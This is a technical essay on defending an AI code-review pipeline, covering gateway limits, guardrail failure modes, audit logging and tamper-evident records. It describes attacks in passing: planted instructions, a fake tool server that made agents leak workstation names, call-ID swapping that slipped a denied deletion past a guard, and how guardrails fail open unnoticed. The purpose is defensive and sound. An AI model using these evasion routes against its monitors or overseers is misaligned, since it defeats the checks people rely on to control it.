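| Models | One tested model and one tested fallback | Hijack a permitted model |
| Tools | None for correctness, file reading for security | Misuse a permitted tool |
| Destinations | One approved provider account | Connect directly from the build machine |
| Spending | $10 per review | Obtain a false approval for about the price of a normal review |
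| Rate | Ten reviews a day for outside contributions | Use up the allowance so that others get no verdict |
| Response schema | The four fields of the strict verdict | Return a false approval in the correct format |

The gateway can enforce a tool limit by checking the list of tools sent with each request to the model. It can also block a response that asks for a tool outside the permitted set. The response schema has to account for the security reviewer's intermediate responses, which are requests to open files, as well as its last response, which is the verdict.

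The spending limit is well above Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review, so it would mainly stop runaway agents and thieves. The rate limit also slows leaks. An attacker who needed 239 approve-or-reject verdicts to extract a key would take 24 days at ten reviews a day.

### Tools the gateway never handles

Many agents run on a company's own machine while the model runs elsewhere. OpenAI calls the software that connects the model to its tools a harness, and notes that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. When the security reviewer's model outputs a request for a file, the harness on the build machine opens the file and sends its contents in the next model call. Both messages pass through the gateway, but the harness opens the file without going through it.

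Web requests are worse because the harness contacts the site directly, so a secret in the address has already leaked by the time the next call reaches the gateway. The gateway could block the model's response that asks for the page, but this is hard if the reviewer has a command line, because that one permitted tool can do almost anything.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded agents' exchanges with their models at a gateway and kept a second record of the conversations to distinguish attacks that the model refused from attacks that the agent's own software blocked. A company that doesn't separate the two could remove the software's restrictions, believing that the model was stopping the attacks.

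The build machine therefore needs its own limits. The company can run the reviewer in a container that has no provider keys, holds a read-only token for one repository, and can connect only to the gateway. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub similarly runs its agents in containers with restricted network access, while proxies and gateways outside the containers handle the credentials. Every tool has to run inside the container, including the one that opens files, which ran outside the sandbox in the Claude Code GitHub Action.

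### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Requiring two approvals helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. The share of harmful changes that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of harmful changes get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer misses 70 percent of the changes that the first one missed, 14 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.7).

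Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem, because the second reviewer misses 20 percent of changes overall whether or not its mistakes overlap with the first reviewer's. When they do overlap, it misses more of the changes that the first reviewer misses, but only 7.5 percent of those that the first one catches.

A team can measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 200 harmful changes in a test copy of the repository. The first should miss about 40. If the second misses about 8 of those 40, their mistakes look independent, but if it misses 28, the second approval adds much less. People or programs should design some of the test changes to fool both reviewers, since a real attacker would choose content that fools both.

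JudgeDeceiver showed that attack text optimised on one model can also work on another, so using models from different providers may not be enough. Giving the reviewers different tasks looks more promising, since no attack in the October 2026 study got past all five stronger reviewers. However, one of those reviewers had an exploit that a real team would lack.

The reviewers can also share weaknesses unrelated to their judgement, such as the same fallback model or compromised gateway. A false claim in the description reaches both reviewers unless one judges the code without seeing the description.

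### Decisions to keep outside the models

OpenAI advises never relying on a model's check alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically. Its example is a coding agent that can open a draft pull request but not merge it.

Tests are a good independent check because a persuasive description can't change their result. But a merge request may change the tests, so the pipeline should take the important ones from the main branch. It should also run them in a job whose results the reviewer can't edit. Passing tests show only that the code handles the cases they cover.

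Merge rules can require an employee's approval for changes to sensitive files. For the billing company, these would include the refund code, login system, pipeline settings and reviewers' instructions. People can't examine every change this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. If 2 percent of Cloudflare's 48,095 monthly merge requests needed a specialist's approval, specialists would have about 32 to review each day.

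An approval should also apply to only one exact version of the change. Dongol describes an email assistant whose user approves a reply, but a hijacked model first uses that approval to send private data. The system then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the model can't use it to send private data instead. For a merge request, the approval should name the commit and be cancelled if anyone adds another commit.

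Some limits belong even closer to the possible damage. The payment system could cap the refunds to any one account, whatever the billing program requests. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a check that turns each proposed action into logical constraints and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. In a money-transfer task that included attempts to split up a forbidden payment, no attack succeeded and the check blocked no legitimate transfers. They tested only two scenarios, both of their own design, and a rule can't stop a harmful action that the person who wrote it didn't foresee.

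### What a restricted reviewer might miss

The main objection to these limits is that a reviewer with less information and fewer tools will find fewer real faults. This is clearly true of some designs. For example, the safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe never reads outside code directly. Instead, a quarantined model converts the code into a formal list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. An agent can use a library from such a list, but a reviewer would need to read the code itself to find faults in it.

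No one seems to have directly measured how many faults code reviewers miss under these restrictions. CaMeL's losses on other tasks suggest that a fixed plan would hurt a reviewer that needs to choose its next step based on what it finds. The October 2026 study doesn't settle the question, because its reviewers differed from earlier ones in more than their ability to run code. A company could test each limit by running the same reviewer with and without it on old changes with known faults.

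Until there is better evidence, restricting what can leave the reviewer makes more sense than restricting what it can read. Provider keys don't help the reviewer find faults, so removing them should not make its reviews worse. Blocking the network stops the reviewer from looking up documentation, but the company can store copies of what the reviewer needs. If the reviewer has to run code, it can do so in the same sealed container.

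Hiding the findings from authors has a drawback, since coding agents repaired far fewer rejected patches when they got no explanation. The company could show full findings to employees who can already read the repository, and give outside contributors only the verdict until an employee has checked the findings.

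## What to do when a check or the log fails

The limits on a reviewer work only while the services that enforce them are running, and every service sometimes stops. When one does, the pipeline must either stop too (fail-closed) or continue without the service (fail-open). A single setting for all failures would be too crude, because a review can fail in four ways that do different amounts of harm.

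| Failure | If the pipeline continues | If the pipeline stops |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot reach the guardrail | The reviewer reads unscanned text | Reviews wait for the guardrail |
| The guardrail answers with an error | The reviewer reads unscanned text that may have caused the error | That review stops |
| The reviewer returns no verdict | Unreviewed code reaches the main branch | The change waits for another review or a person |
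| It cannot write to the log | An approval takes effect without a record | Verdicts wait for the log |

In the billing example, the pipeline should fail closed in all four cases, because an approval automatically merges code that pays out money. The case for failing closed is weakest when a guardrail is unreachable, since guardrails miss most adaptive attacks even when running. A coding assistant could reasonably fail open in that case if a reviewer will check its code later, although secrets in its prompts might then reach the provider unscanned.

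An error is more suspicious than an outage. An outage usually has nothing to do with the merge request, but an attacker may be able to cause an error with very long or oddly encoded text. If the guardrail fails open on errors, that text gets through.

### Default settings in gateway products

Products differ in what they do by default when a check fails. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes an interface that lets any guardrail service connect to the gateway, with two settings for handling failures. One covers an unreachable service, including timeouts and the errors a load balancer returns when the service is down. The other covers every kind of error, including a reply that LiteLLM cannot parse. Both block the request by default. If an operator sets the broader one to fail open, it overrides the narrower one, and LiteLLM skips the guardrail after any failure and logs the bypass with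 the call's ID. LiteLLM still blocks the request if the guardrail returns a valid decision to block it.

The integration described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open by default. Cygnal scores each text from 0 to 1. If it times out, returns an error or gives a score outside that range, LiteLLM logs the failure and lets the request through. The recommended configuration keeps this default.

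The table gives the defaults in the documentation as of early December 2026.

| Guardrail set-up | Service unreachable | Error or invalid reply |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Blocks | Blocks |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan Cygnal | Passes | Passes |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Blocks | Blocks |
| AISIX, version 0.11.0 or later | Blocks | Blocks |
| Mend's guardrail library | Passes | Passes |

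The names of these settings can be misleading. Mend's *Error handling* calls its default "fail-safe", but this setting lets the request continue after a guardrail fails to run. The setting that stops the request is called "fail-secure".

An upgrade can also change what an old configuration does. In version 0.11.0, API7 changed the AISIX default from passing to blocking, which affects any configuration file that leaves the setting out. The fail-open setting also used to have no effect on AISIX's keyword and personal-data guardrails. It now applies to them, so an existing fail-open line can start letting unreadable text through.

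Fail-open settings also differ in which failures they cover. In LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* integration, the setting for an unreachable service also covers invalid replies. In the integration from NeuralTrust, a security company, it covers every unsuccessful reply, including rejected credentials and "too many requests". An expired key would therefore turn off the guardrail until someone noticed the warnings in the log. An attacker might be able to do the same by sending so much text that the guardrail starts refusing requests.

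### Failures that the gateway cannot see

Fiddler, which sells a guardrail that connects through LiteLLM's generic interface, has a third setting for failures inside its own service. According to Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, when a detector times out, LiteLLM still receives a normal reply with a success code. LiteLLM therefore treats the check as successful, and neither of its own settings applies. Fiddler's setting lets the request through by default, so an operator who wants to fail closed has to change it.

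The same setting covers text that is too long to scan. By default, Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request, starting with the newest message, and skips any message that does not fit. A single source file longer than that would apparently go unscanned, and by default the request would proceed. If the setting is closed, Fiddler blocks the request.

Fiddler also warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the broader error setting but silently ignore it. The gateway then probably fails closed, which is the safer error, because LiteLLM describes blocking as its earlier behaviour. An operator who had chosen to fail open would find reviews stopping instead. Reading the configuration file cannot confirm that the setting is in effect, because the file looks the same either way.

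A team can check whether requests still reach the model when the guardrail fails by breaking the guardrail on purpose in a test copy of the pipeline. It should test what happens when the service is off, hangs, returns an error, or returns a malformed reply. For a service like Fiddler's, it should also send text over the length limit. The team should repeat these tests after every upgrade.

### The order of an audited call

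The pipeline can make sure that no verdict takes effect without a record by doing four things in a fixed order:

1. **Store the intent.** The pipeline gives the call an ID, records that it is about to request the review, and waits for the log to confirm. Without confirmation, it does not make the call.
2. **Make the call.** It sends the request through the gateway with the same ID. If a required guardrail fails, the call times out or the strict verdict reader rejects the answer, the result is no verdict.
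3. **Store the outcome.** It records the result under the same ID, even if the result is no verdict, and again waits for confirmation. Without confirmation, it returns no verdict.
4. **Release the verdict.** It passes the verdict to the program that merges code, which looks up the outcome in the log before acting.

Without the record of intent, a crash during the call could leave the pipeline's log with no sign that the company's code had gone to a provider. If the pipeline released the verdict before storing the outcome, a crash between those two steps could leave a merged change with no recorded approval.

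Vault, a program for storing secrets, works in a similar way. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault logs each request and response under a shared identifier and responds only if at least one of its log destinations can record them. OpenBao, an open-source version of Vault, has the same rule.

Kubernetes is less strict. Its *Auditing* page, for version 1.36, describes a mode that rejects a request if the system cannot log its arrival, but the documented rule does not extend to logging the response. The sample policy on the same page leaves out arrival records, so the strict mode would probably have no effect for a team that copied it. When Kubernetes sends its log to another server, by default it buffers events and drops them if the buffer overflows.

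LiteLLM's log is not designed to hold back a verdict until it has been recorded. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* recommends writing spending updates to the database every 60 seconds rather than after each request. It also describes an option, meant only for private networks, that lets requests continue while the database is down, though log writes then fail or wait. That may be good enough for tracking costs, but a review pipeline should write its own records of intent and outcome and compare them with the gateway's log.

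### A crash after each step

| Last step completed | What the log contains | What is known | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The pipeline had not made this call | Start the review |
| Intent stored | Intent | The call may or may not have gone out | Treat as no verdict |
| Call answered | Intent | The log looks the same as in the row above, and the answer is lost | Treat as no verdict |
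| Outcome stored | Intent and outcome | The verdict is known, but the merge program may not have received it | Release the stored verdict if the commit is unchanged |
| Verdict released | Intent and outcome | The merge program may have acted | Check the repository first |

If the log has an intent but no outcome, the company should assume that the provider received the prompt. The gateway's log or the bill may show whether it did, but confirming that the call took place doesn't recover the verdict. ngrok, which runs an AI gateway, bills for an attempt only once the response reaches the client, and advises customers to record the request ID that comes with each response.

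The log can also save an outcome but lose its connection before confirming, so the pipeline returns no verdict even though the log holds an approval. Before retrying, the pipeline should look up the ID and use any outcome it finds. The merge program must ignore a verdict it has already acted on, since the pipeline may release the same one twice.

Each retry gives a harmful change another chance of approval, because reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same code. Suppose a harmful change has a 20 percent chance of approval in each review, and an attacker can crash the pipeline after every rejection but before step 3. In three attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The pipeline should limit retries and send the change to a person after, say, two unfinished reviews.

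### What streaming and tool calls change

When Fiddler checks a streamed answer, the first piece reaches the client in about a second, but the check may take up to 12 seconds. If Fiddler blocks the answer, the client gets the error message only after it has received the whole answer. A program that acts as soon as it sees an approval would merge the change despite the block. The verdict reader therefore has to wait for the stream to end and treat an error at any point as no verdict.

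Some gateways don't enforce their checks on streamed answers. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, one of its two interfaces checks a streamed answer and logs the result, but delivers the answer regardless of the result. The other holds the full answer until the check is complete. MuleSoft's guardrail policy does not check streamed answers. The simplest solution is to turn off streaming for review calls.

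Tool calls make it harder to keep the steps of an audited call in order, because a tool can act before there is a verdict to withhold. If the security reviewer posts a comment and the log then fails, withholding the verdict does not remove the comment. The software that runs the tools therefore needs to record the intended action before each tool call and the outcome after it.

After a crash, the pipeline can safely repeat a tool call that only reads a file, but repeating one that sends a message could send it twice. To avoid this, the pipeline has to check at the destination whether the message arrived before resending it, or use a tool that ignores a second request with the same ID.

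A guardrail may also run successfully without receiving text from tools. According to Fiddler, LiteLLM began passing tool results to it in version 1.97.0. Until version 1.103.0, LiteLLM also left out the arguments of earlier tool calls when a request used Anthropic's message format. On a version before 1.97.0, the files that the security reviewer opened would have gone unscanned, and no failure setting would have helped because every check would have reported success.

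### What NIST requires when logging fails

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers failures of audit logging in its control AU-5. When logging fails, an organisation must alert the people it has named, within a time limit it has set. It must also take any further actions it has chosen, such as shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records or no longer producing records, though it may decide that an alert is enough.

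A pipeline could comply with the basic control and still merge changes it had not recorded. Overwriting old records would be a poor choice, because an attacker could flood the log to erase evidence of an earlier attack.

AU-5 has five optional enhancements, and the fourth is closest to failing closed. It requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless the organisation has another way to log. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that this enhancement is not in any of NIST's baselines, the sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, so a company that wants its pipeline to stop has to choose that itself. The high baseline does add real-time alerts and a warning when log storage is filling up.

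A partial shutdown would suit the billing company. Reviews and merges would stop, but developers could keep writing code if the company accepted that some calls from coding assistants would go unrecorded.

### What it costs to stop

Suppose a review needs the gateway, the guardrail, the model provider and the log, and each is available 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available

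0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996, or 99.6 percent of the time.

The pipeline would stop for the other 0.4 percent of the time, about 35 hours a year. At Cloudflare's reported rate of about 182 reviews an hour, that would delay about 6,400 of 1.6 million reviews a year.

Letting only the guardrail fail open would shorten the stoppage by nine hours, to about 26 hours, but about 1,600 reviews a year would go ahead unscanned. That would be a small share if outages were random, but an attacker may be able to wait for an outage or cause one.

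The 35-hour total depends little on the assumption that outages are independent. It would be almost the same if they never overlapped, though only about nine hours if they all happened at once. Independence matters much more when a company adds backups. A second guardrail and a second log, each as reliable as the first and failing independently, would cut the stoppage to about 17.5 hours. The reduction would be smaller if both copies were in the same data centre or ran the same faulty software.

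Retries can get a review through many short outages, and the added delay is small compared with the minutes a review already takes. LiteLLM can resend a guardrail check up to five times after a timeout or a lost connection. With a five-second timeout and one retry, the longest wait would be ten seconds.

A service that responds slowly can do more damage than one that is down. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes databases that briefly stopped responding. The gateway froze while trying to reconnect and missed its health checks, so Kubernetes killed and restarted it. LiteLLM's *December Townhall Updates* makes the same point about Redis, a fast data store that the gateway uses for rate limits and caching. If Redis is down, the gateway can move on at once, but if Redis still accepts connections, each operation may take 20 to 30 seconds to time out. Every call to a required service therefore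 needs a short time limit, after which the pipeline treats the service as failed.

### Can an attacker halt all reviews?

Failing closed could let attackers stop the company's work. For example, they could open hundreds of merge requests containing text that the guardrail will block, or files large enough to fill the log's storage.

A block should stop only the merge request that caused it. But a flood that exhausts a shared resource, such as the guardrail's rate limit or the log's disk, could stop every review. If the pipeline failed open, the same flood would turn off the checks and let a harmful change through. A stoppage is easier to notice than a harmful change, and the company can recover from it by running the delayed reviews.

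Quotas limit how much of a shared resource one tenant can use. According to API7's *Headers and Error Codes*, AISIX refuses a request over the limit and reports which limit applied and how many seconds to wait. If a request uses several models and one of them exceeds its own limit, AISIX gives no waiting time, so the pipeline needs a default wait. The company should set quotas for log storage as well as for calls.

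Queues keep delayed reviews from getting lost, but they take time to clear. After a one-hour stoppage, a pipeline with 20 percent spare capacity would need five hours to catch up. Each tenant should have its own queue, so that a flood from one doesn't push everyone else's reviews to the back. Another of NIST's AU-5 enhancements lets a system delay or reject traffic that its log storage can't handle.

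Backup services help if the main one fails outright instead of hanging. HashiCorp recommends giving Vault several log destinations, because Vault can continue as long as one of them records the request. The complete history may then be spread over several logs. But if a write to any destination hangs, Vault's requests hang too, even if the other destinations are working.

The billing company also needs a way to merge an urgent fix during an outage, for example if the refund program is paying customers twice. Vault has no such exception, and HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* says that administrators must first restore a log destination. The company could instead allow an emergency override in which a named employee reads the code and approves one exact commit. The pipeline would store that approval in a separate log before merging. NIST's fifth enhancement describes such an alternative log,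 which may be simpler than the main one.

The override should depend on the employee's login, not just a phrase in a comment, because the author of the change could write that phrase. The record should show that a person made the decision and still mark the AI review as no verdict. The approval should expire within an hour or so, and someone else should examine each use afterwards. If employees use the override on far more than 0.6 percent of merge requests, the share at Cloudflare, they are probably avoiding reviews rather than dealing with emergencies.

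## What the audit record should contain

Suppose a customer reports in March that the billing company has paid the same refund twice, and engineers trace the fault to the change that both reviewers approved in December. An investigator has to find out whether a reviewer missed the fault, followed a planted instruction, received only part of the code, or never ran. Each case needs a different repair, and by March the main evidence is whatever the pipeline stored when the change was reviewed.

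The audit record must show an investigator who made the call and for whom, the exact text the reviewer received, which model judged it, and under which instructions. It must also show which checks ran, failed or were missing, and whether the response came from a model or a cache. It must include the response itself, what the pipeline did with it, and whether anyone overruled the result.

### The record for the refund change

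The audit record for one call consists of three log entries, because the facts become available at different times and the pipeline should never edit a stored entry. The pipeline writes the intent before the call and the outcome after it, and the merge program adds an entry for the action it took. These are the entries for the correctness reviewer.

| Intent field | Refund change | What it tells the investigator |
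|---|---|---|
| Entry | 90411, intent | Whether the sequence has a gap |
| IDs | Call C-7021, review R-482 | Which other entries belong to this call |
| Time | December 3, 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | What else was happening |
| Caller | Virtual key "billing-correctness", build job 88213 | Which program made the call |
| On behalf of | Coding agent 3, started by M. Ortiz for ticket 7719 | Who set the work in motion |
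| Authors | Coding agent 3, one customer | Who could have planted text |
| Content | Commit 9f3c2ab, 48,210 bytes, nothing cut, keyed hash, storage reference | What the reviewer received |
| Instructions | Version 14 | What the reviewer had to look for |
| Model requested | Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | What the pipeline asked for |

| Outcome field | Refund change | What it tells the investigator |
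|---|---|---|
| Entry | 90412, outcome, 14:05:50 UTC | How long the call took |
| IDs | Call C-7021, review R-482 | Which intent this completes |
| Model that answered | Claude Opus 4.6, because 4.7 was overloaded | Which model to test again |
| Provider's details | Account, response ID, 12,904 tokens in, 38 out | Whether the provider can confirm the call |
| Gateway cache | Off | Whether a model read this version at all |
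| Checks | Policy 31: injection scan and secret scan both completed, no match | Which checks ran, and under which rules |
| Answer | Ended normally, keyed hash, storage reference | What came back |
| Verdict | Approve, 0 critical findings | How the pipeline read the answer |

| Action field | Refund change | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 90418, action, 14:09:37 UTC | When the verdict took effect |
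| Action | Merged 9f3c2ab into the main branch | What the pipeline did |
| Basis | Outcomes of reviews R-482 and R-483 | Which approvals it relied on |
| Override | None | Whether a person set a result aside |

The caller, the person behind the work and the text's authors can all be different. The gateway can fill in the caller from the virtual key, but only the pipeline can record that part of the prompt came from a customer's complaint. Without the authors field, an investigator who found a planted instruction in the prompt would have to trace its origin through the ticket's history, if the ticket still existed.

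The audit record should identify the reviewed text by a keyed hash as well as the commit, because people can edit a description or ticket after the review without changing the commit. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can calculate, and an investigator can use it to confirm the exact text later. The record should also include a reference to an encrypted copy of the text.

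A version number for the instructions is useful only if the company keeps every old version and records who made each change. *AI Gateway Compliance Controls* (Lin, 2025) recommends a separate record of configuration changes, which an investigator can match to the calls made under each version. This matters because small edits to a judge's criteria can make the judge less accurate without lowering its score on the usual tests, as Ding and colleagues found.

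The security reviewer needs more entries because it makes a model call after almost every file it opens. Each model call gets its own ID under review R-483, and each tool call gets an entry with the file's path and hash. The investigator can use these entries to check whether the reviewer opened the file containing the faulty line.

Each override needs its own entry with the employee's login, the exact commit, the reason and the expiry time. The entry should also include the review result the employee overrode, because overruling a rejection is different from merging a fix while the reviewer was down.

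### What NIST and OpenTelemetry leave out

According to Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, NIST's control AU-3 requires audit records to include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The control is in NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it applies far more widely than the AU-5 enhancement for stopping when logging fails.

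AU-3 is deliberately general. An entry such as "AI review, 14:05, build server 4, billing pipeline, success, merge request 482" would arguably satisfy it. But "success" might mean only that the call finished, and a finished call can still return a rejection.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has more specific conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields of the span, or record, for each call to a model. It always requires only the kind of operation and the provider's name, which can be wrong because a service may forward calls to another company's models. It also recommends recording the model that answered, the response ID, the reason the answer ended and the token counts.

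| Question | AU-3 | OpenTelemetry's span for a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Who called? | Identity required | No field for the caller |
| What text did the model receive? | Not specified | Optional, off by default |
| Which model answered? | Not specified | Recommended |
| Which version of the instructions? | Not specified | Text optional, no version |
| Which guardrails ran? | Not specified | No field |
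| Did the gateway's cache answer? | Not specified | No field |
| What was the verdict? | Outcome required, verdict not specified | Only in the optional answer text |
| Who overrode it? | Identity, if the override is a logged event | No field |

The convention's cache fields count tokens from the provider's prompt cache, so they would not show an answer that came from the gateway's cache.

Monitoring data is also weak as audit evidence because many systems keep only a sample of spans to save money. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but a review pipeline has to keep every record, since a dropped record could be the one for the refund change. The company can still use OpenTelemetry's field names where they fit and add its own for the verdict, checks and overrides.

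The field names may change too. According to TrueFoundry, the AI conventions moved to a separate repository with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions and still had "Development" status in August 2026. A proposal by the GitHub user eeee2345 would add fields for threat checks, including the rule that matched and the action taken. The action can be allow, block, warn or ask, but none of these values covers a check that failed or never ran.

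### An empty guardrail field

The audit record needs an explicit result for each required check. If a blank field can mean that a guardrail found nothing, crashed, skipped the text or was never switched on, an investigator cannot tell whether the prompt was clean or unscanned.

| Result | What happened to the text | Should an approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no match | The check read all of it | Yes |
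| Matched, blocked | It went no further | No |
| Matched, monitor mode | It continued unchanged | Only after a person has looked |
| Incomplete | Part of it continued unscanned | No |
| Failed, let through | It continued unscanned | No |
| Not run | It continued unscanned | No |
| Blank | Unknown | No |

The pipeline can take the list of required checks from the policy version and look for one result for each. A missing result counts as "not run", even if the gateway reported no error.

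API7's documentation for AISIX shows how a simpler format can obscure guardrail failures. AISIX has one field for why a failed guardrail let traffic through, and if two guardrails fail on the same request, the field keeps only the first reason. A request can also have both a bypass and a block on record, when the input check fails and lets the prompt through and an output check then blocks the provider's answer. Someone who searched the log only for blocked requests would conclude that the guardrails had worked, although the provider had received an unscanned prompt.

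An empty bypass field doesn't prove a full scan. When AISIX receives a batch response containing bytes it can't decode, it scans what it can read and records no bypass for the rest.

A guardrail in monitor mode can find a match and leave the text unchanged, so the log entry should record both what the detector found and what the gateway did with the text.

### Logging the call that ran

Two programs can interpret the same message differently, so a guard may approve and log one call while the executor runs another. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend logging what the executor receives next to the approved call. This reveals the mismatch only afterwards, but without it the log would support the wrong conclusion about what ran.

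One attack used a fake tool server that copied a well-known file-reading tool and added a required field. The agent read a note explaining that the field should contain the user's workstation name. The models filled it in correctly in 29 of 30 trials, and the name went to the attacker's server. The guard checked the call against the original tool's description, which had no such field, so it approved the call and logged only the file path.

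The log needs the tool's name and arguments as the executor received them, because the ID of an approved call isn't enough to identify what ran. In another test, the guard approved a request to read one file and denied a request to delete another. The researchers then swapped, repeated or removed the IDs that linked the calls to their results, and the deletion ran in 10 of 18 trials. With a repeated ID, the guard's log showed an approval for the ID under which the deletion ran.

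A guardrail at the gateway can also change a review call, for example by masking an email address in the customer's complaint, so that the provider receives different text from what the pipeline sent. The gateway should therefore record its own hash of the message it forwarded and the name of any rule that altered the message. Similarly, the merge program should record the verdict and commit it acted on, rather than copying them from the outcome entry.

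Matching hashes do not prove that the answer came from the model. An intruder in the gateway could replace the answer and log the replacement, and the pipeline would then store the same false text.

### Making changes to the log visible

A hash chain shows whether anyone has altered an old entry. If *r(i)* is the *i*th entry and *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, the log calculates

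*h(i)* = *H*(*h(i − 1)*, *r(i)*)

Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h(0)*.

Suppose the correctness reviewer had rejected the refund change, and an intruder later edits entry 90412 to read "approve". The edited entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the intruder replaces that hash too, entry 90413 no longer matches its own hash, which covered the old hash of entry 90412.

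The intruder can fix this by recalculating every hash from 90412 to the end of the log, which would make the chain consistent again. At three entries per review, Cloudflare's 131,246 reviews in a month would produce 393,738 entries, and an ordinary computer could recalculate all their hashes in seconds. The chain alone therefore protects against someone who can edit individual entries but not someone who controls the whole log.

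The remedy is to copy the latest hash, with its entry number, to a place the log's administrators cannot change, such as write-once storage in an account run by another team or an outside timestamping service. If the outside copy for entry 90500 was made before the edit, anyone can recalculate the chain up to that entry and see that its hash no longer matches the copy. No known method can find a false entry that produces the old hash. Anyone can also use the entry number to check whether the end of the log has been deleted.

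Entries written since the last copy can still be changed. At Cloudflare's rate of about 182 reviews an hour, copying the hash every ten minutes would leave up to about 30 reviews exposed, and copying it every minute would leave about three. For refund code, the merge program could also wait until an outside copy covers both approvals. The wait would be short compared with the review, but merging would depend on one more service.

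The outside copy must not depend on the gateway, because an intruder there could send a false hash or none at all. The other team should raise an alarm when an expected hash doesn't arrive.

Checking a simple chain requires all the entries in between, which could mean showing human resources records to the billing team's auditor. Giving each tenant its own chain avoids this. A larger log can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can then check any one of the 393,738 entries with at most 19 other hashes, without seeing the other entries.

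A valid hash chain can still contain false entries. If a program logs the wrong verdict, the chain remains valid, and a hash stored outside the log proves only that the entry has not changed since. Separate logs help because an intruder has to falsify all of them. Liu and colleagues tested an append-only log on the client, among other defences against malicious gateways. A client's log can't stop the gateway from changing an answer, but someone who controls only the gateway can't rewrite that log later.

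### Finding calls that bypassed the gateway

Even a complete, unaltered gateway log contains only the calls that reached the gateway. The provider has its own records because it charges for the calls. If only the gateway should use a provider key, every call under that key should appear in both the gateway log and the provider's records.

| Gateway log | Provider's records | Possible explanations |
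|---|---|---|
| Missing | Present | A program bypassed the gateway, a thief used the key, or the gateway lost an entry |
| Present | Missing | The gateway's cache answered, the call failed on the way, or something in the gateway invented the answer |
| Present | Present, with different token counts | The text changed on the way, or the two count tokens differently |

If the provider's records include response IDs, the company can use them to match calls one by one. Otherwise it has to compare totals for each key, model and hour. If the gateway logged 4,300 calls in a day and the provider counted 4,312, at least 12 calls are missing from the gateway's log. There could be more, because any calls the gateway logged that never reached the provider would offset some of the missing ones.

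Small differences between the gateway's record and the provider's report can have harmless causes. A call that starts just before midnight may fall on different days in the two records, and some providers report cached tokens separately. OpenTelemetry recommends including cached tokens in the input total, so a gateway that follows it could show more input tokens than such a provider's report for the same call. The company should agree on a counting method first and then investigate any difference that remains.

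Theft may be easier to detect, because a thief can use a leaked provider key heavily, and the provider's usage records would then include requests that are missing from the company's own gateway log.

Whoever compares the gateway's log with the provider's records should download those records directly from the provider, using a login the gateway does not hold. An intruder who can edit the gateway's log could also edit a usage report that passed through the gateway.

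Review pipelines that connect directly to a provider, as Anthropic advises for unattended builds, need their own provider key so that the company can compare the provider's records for that key with the pipeline's log. If the pipeline and the gateway shared a key, the pipeline's legitimate calls would look like attempts to bypass the gateway, making real bypasses hard to find.

This method can't find calls made through an account the company doesn't know about, such as an employee's personal subscription, because those calls appear in neither set of records. Blocking build machines from contacting providers directly is better protection, and the firewall's log can show attempts.

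A provider's records also can't show that a change merged without review. To find such changes, the company has to start from the repository. An ordinary program can list every commit that reached the main branch, look for a matching action entry, and check that the outcomes named in the entry exist, cover the same commit and contain approvals. A merge without a complete set of these records is either unreviewed or unrecorded, and the company should treat both cases the same way until it knows which it is.

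### Full text or hashes

The investigator in the refund case would want the full prompt. With it, they can look for a planted instruction and rerun the reviewer to see which sentence changed the verdict. But full prompts also contain secrets and personal data.

Lin recommends logging only metadata by default and deciding separately whether to capture full text. OpenTelemetry also leaves out prompts and answers by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, but it has not yet defined a common format for that reference.

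| What the company stores | What an investigator can do | What a thief can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read it and repeat the review | Everything |
| Plain hash | Confirm a text they already have | Any text they can guess |
| Keyed hash | The same, with the key | Almost nothing without the key |
| Encrypted text | Read it and repeat the review, with the key | Almost nothing without the key |

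A plain hash protects a random provider key, because nobody can try all the possible values, but it does not protect a text that has only a few possible values. If the log held plain hashes of verdicts, a reader could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched.

Even a long text can be easy to guess from its hash if most of it is predictable. Suppose the human-resources team uses a 2,000-character prompt in which only the employee's name and diagnosis change. With 5,000 employees and 50 common diagnoses, there are 250,000 possible prompts, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds. A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key is not stored with the log.

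For the billing pipeline, a sensible arrangement is to put the metadata and keyed hashes in the main log and the encrypted text in a separate store. An engineer looking into a slow review can read the metadata. An investigator needs a second person's approval to decrypt the text, and the store records each decryption. The company may not need another copy of the code if the repository keeps the reviewed commit, but it should check this first, because repositories can discard commits that no branch uses.

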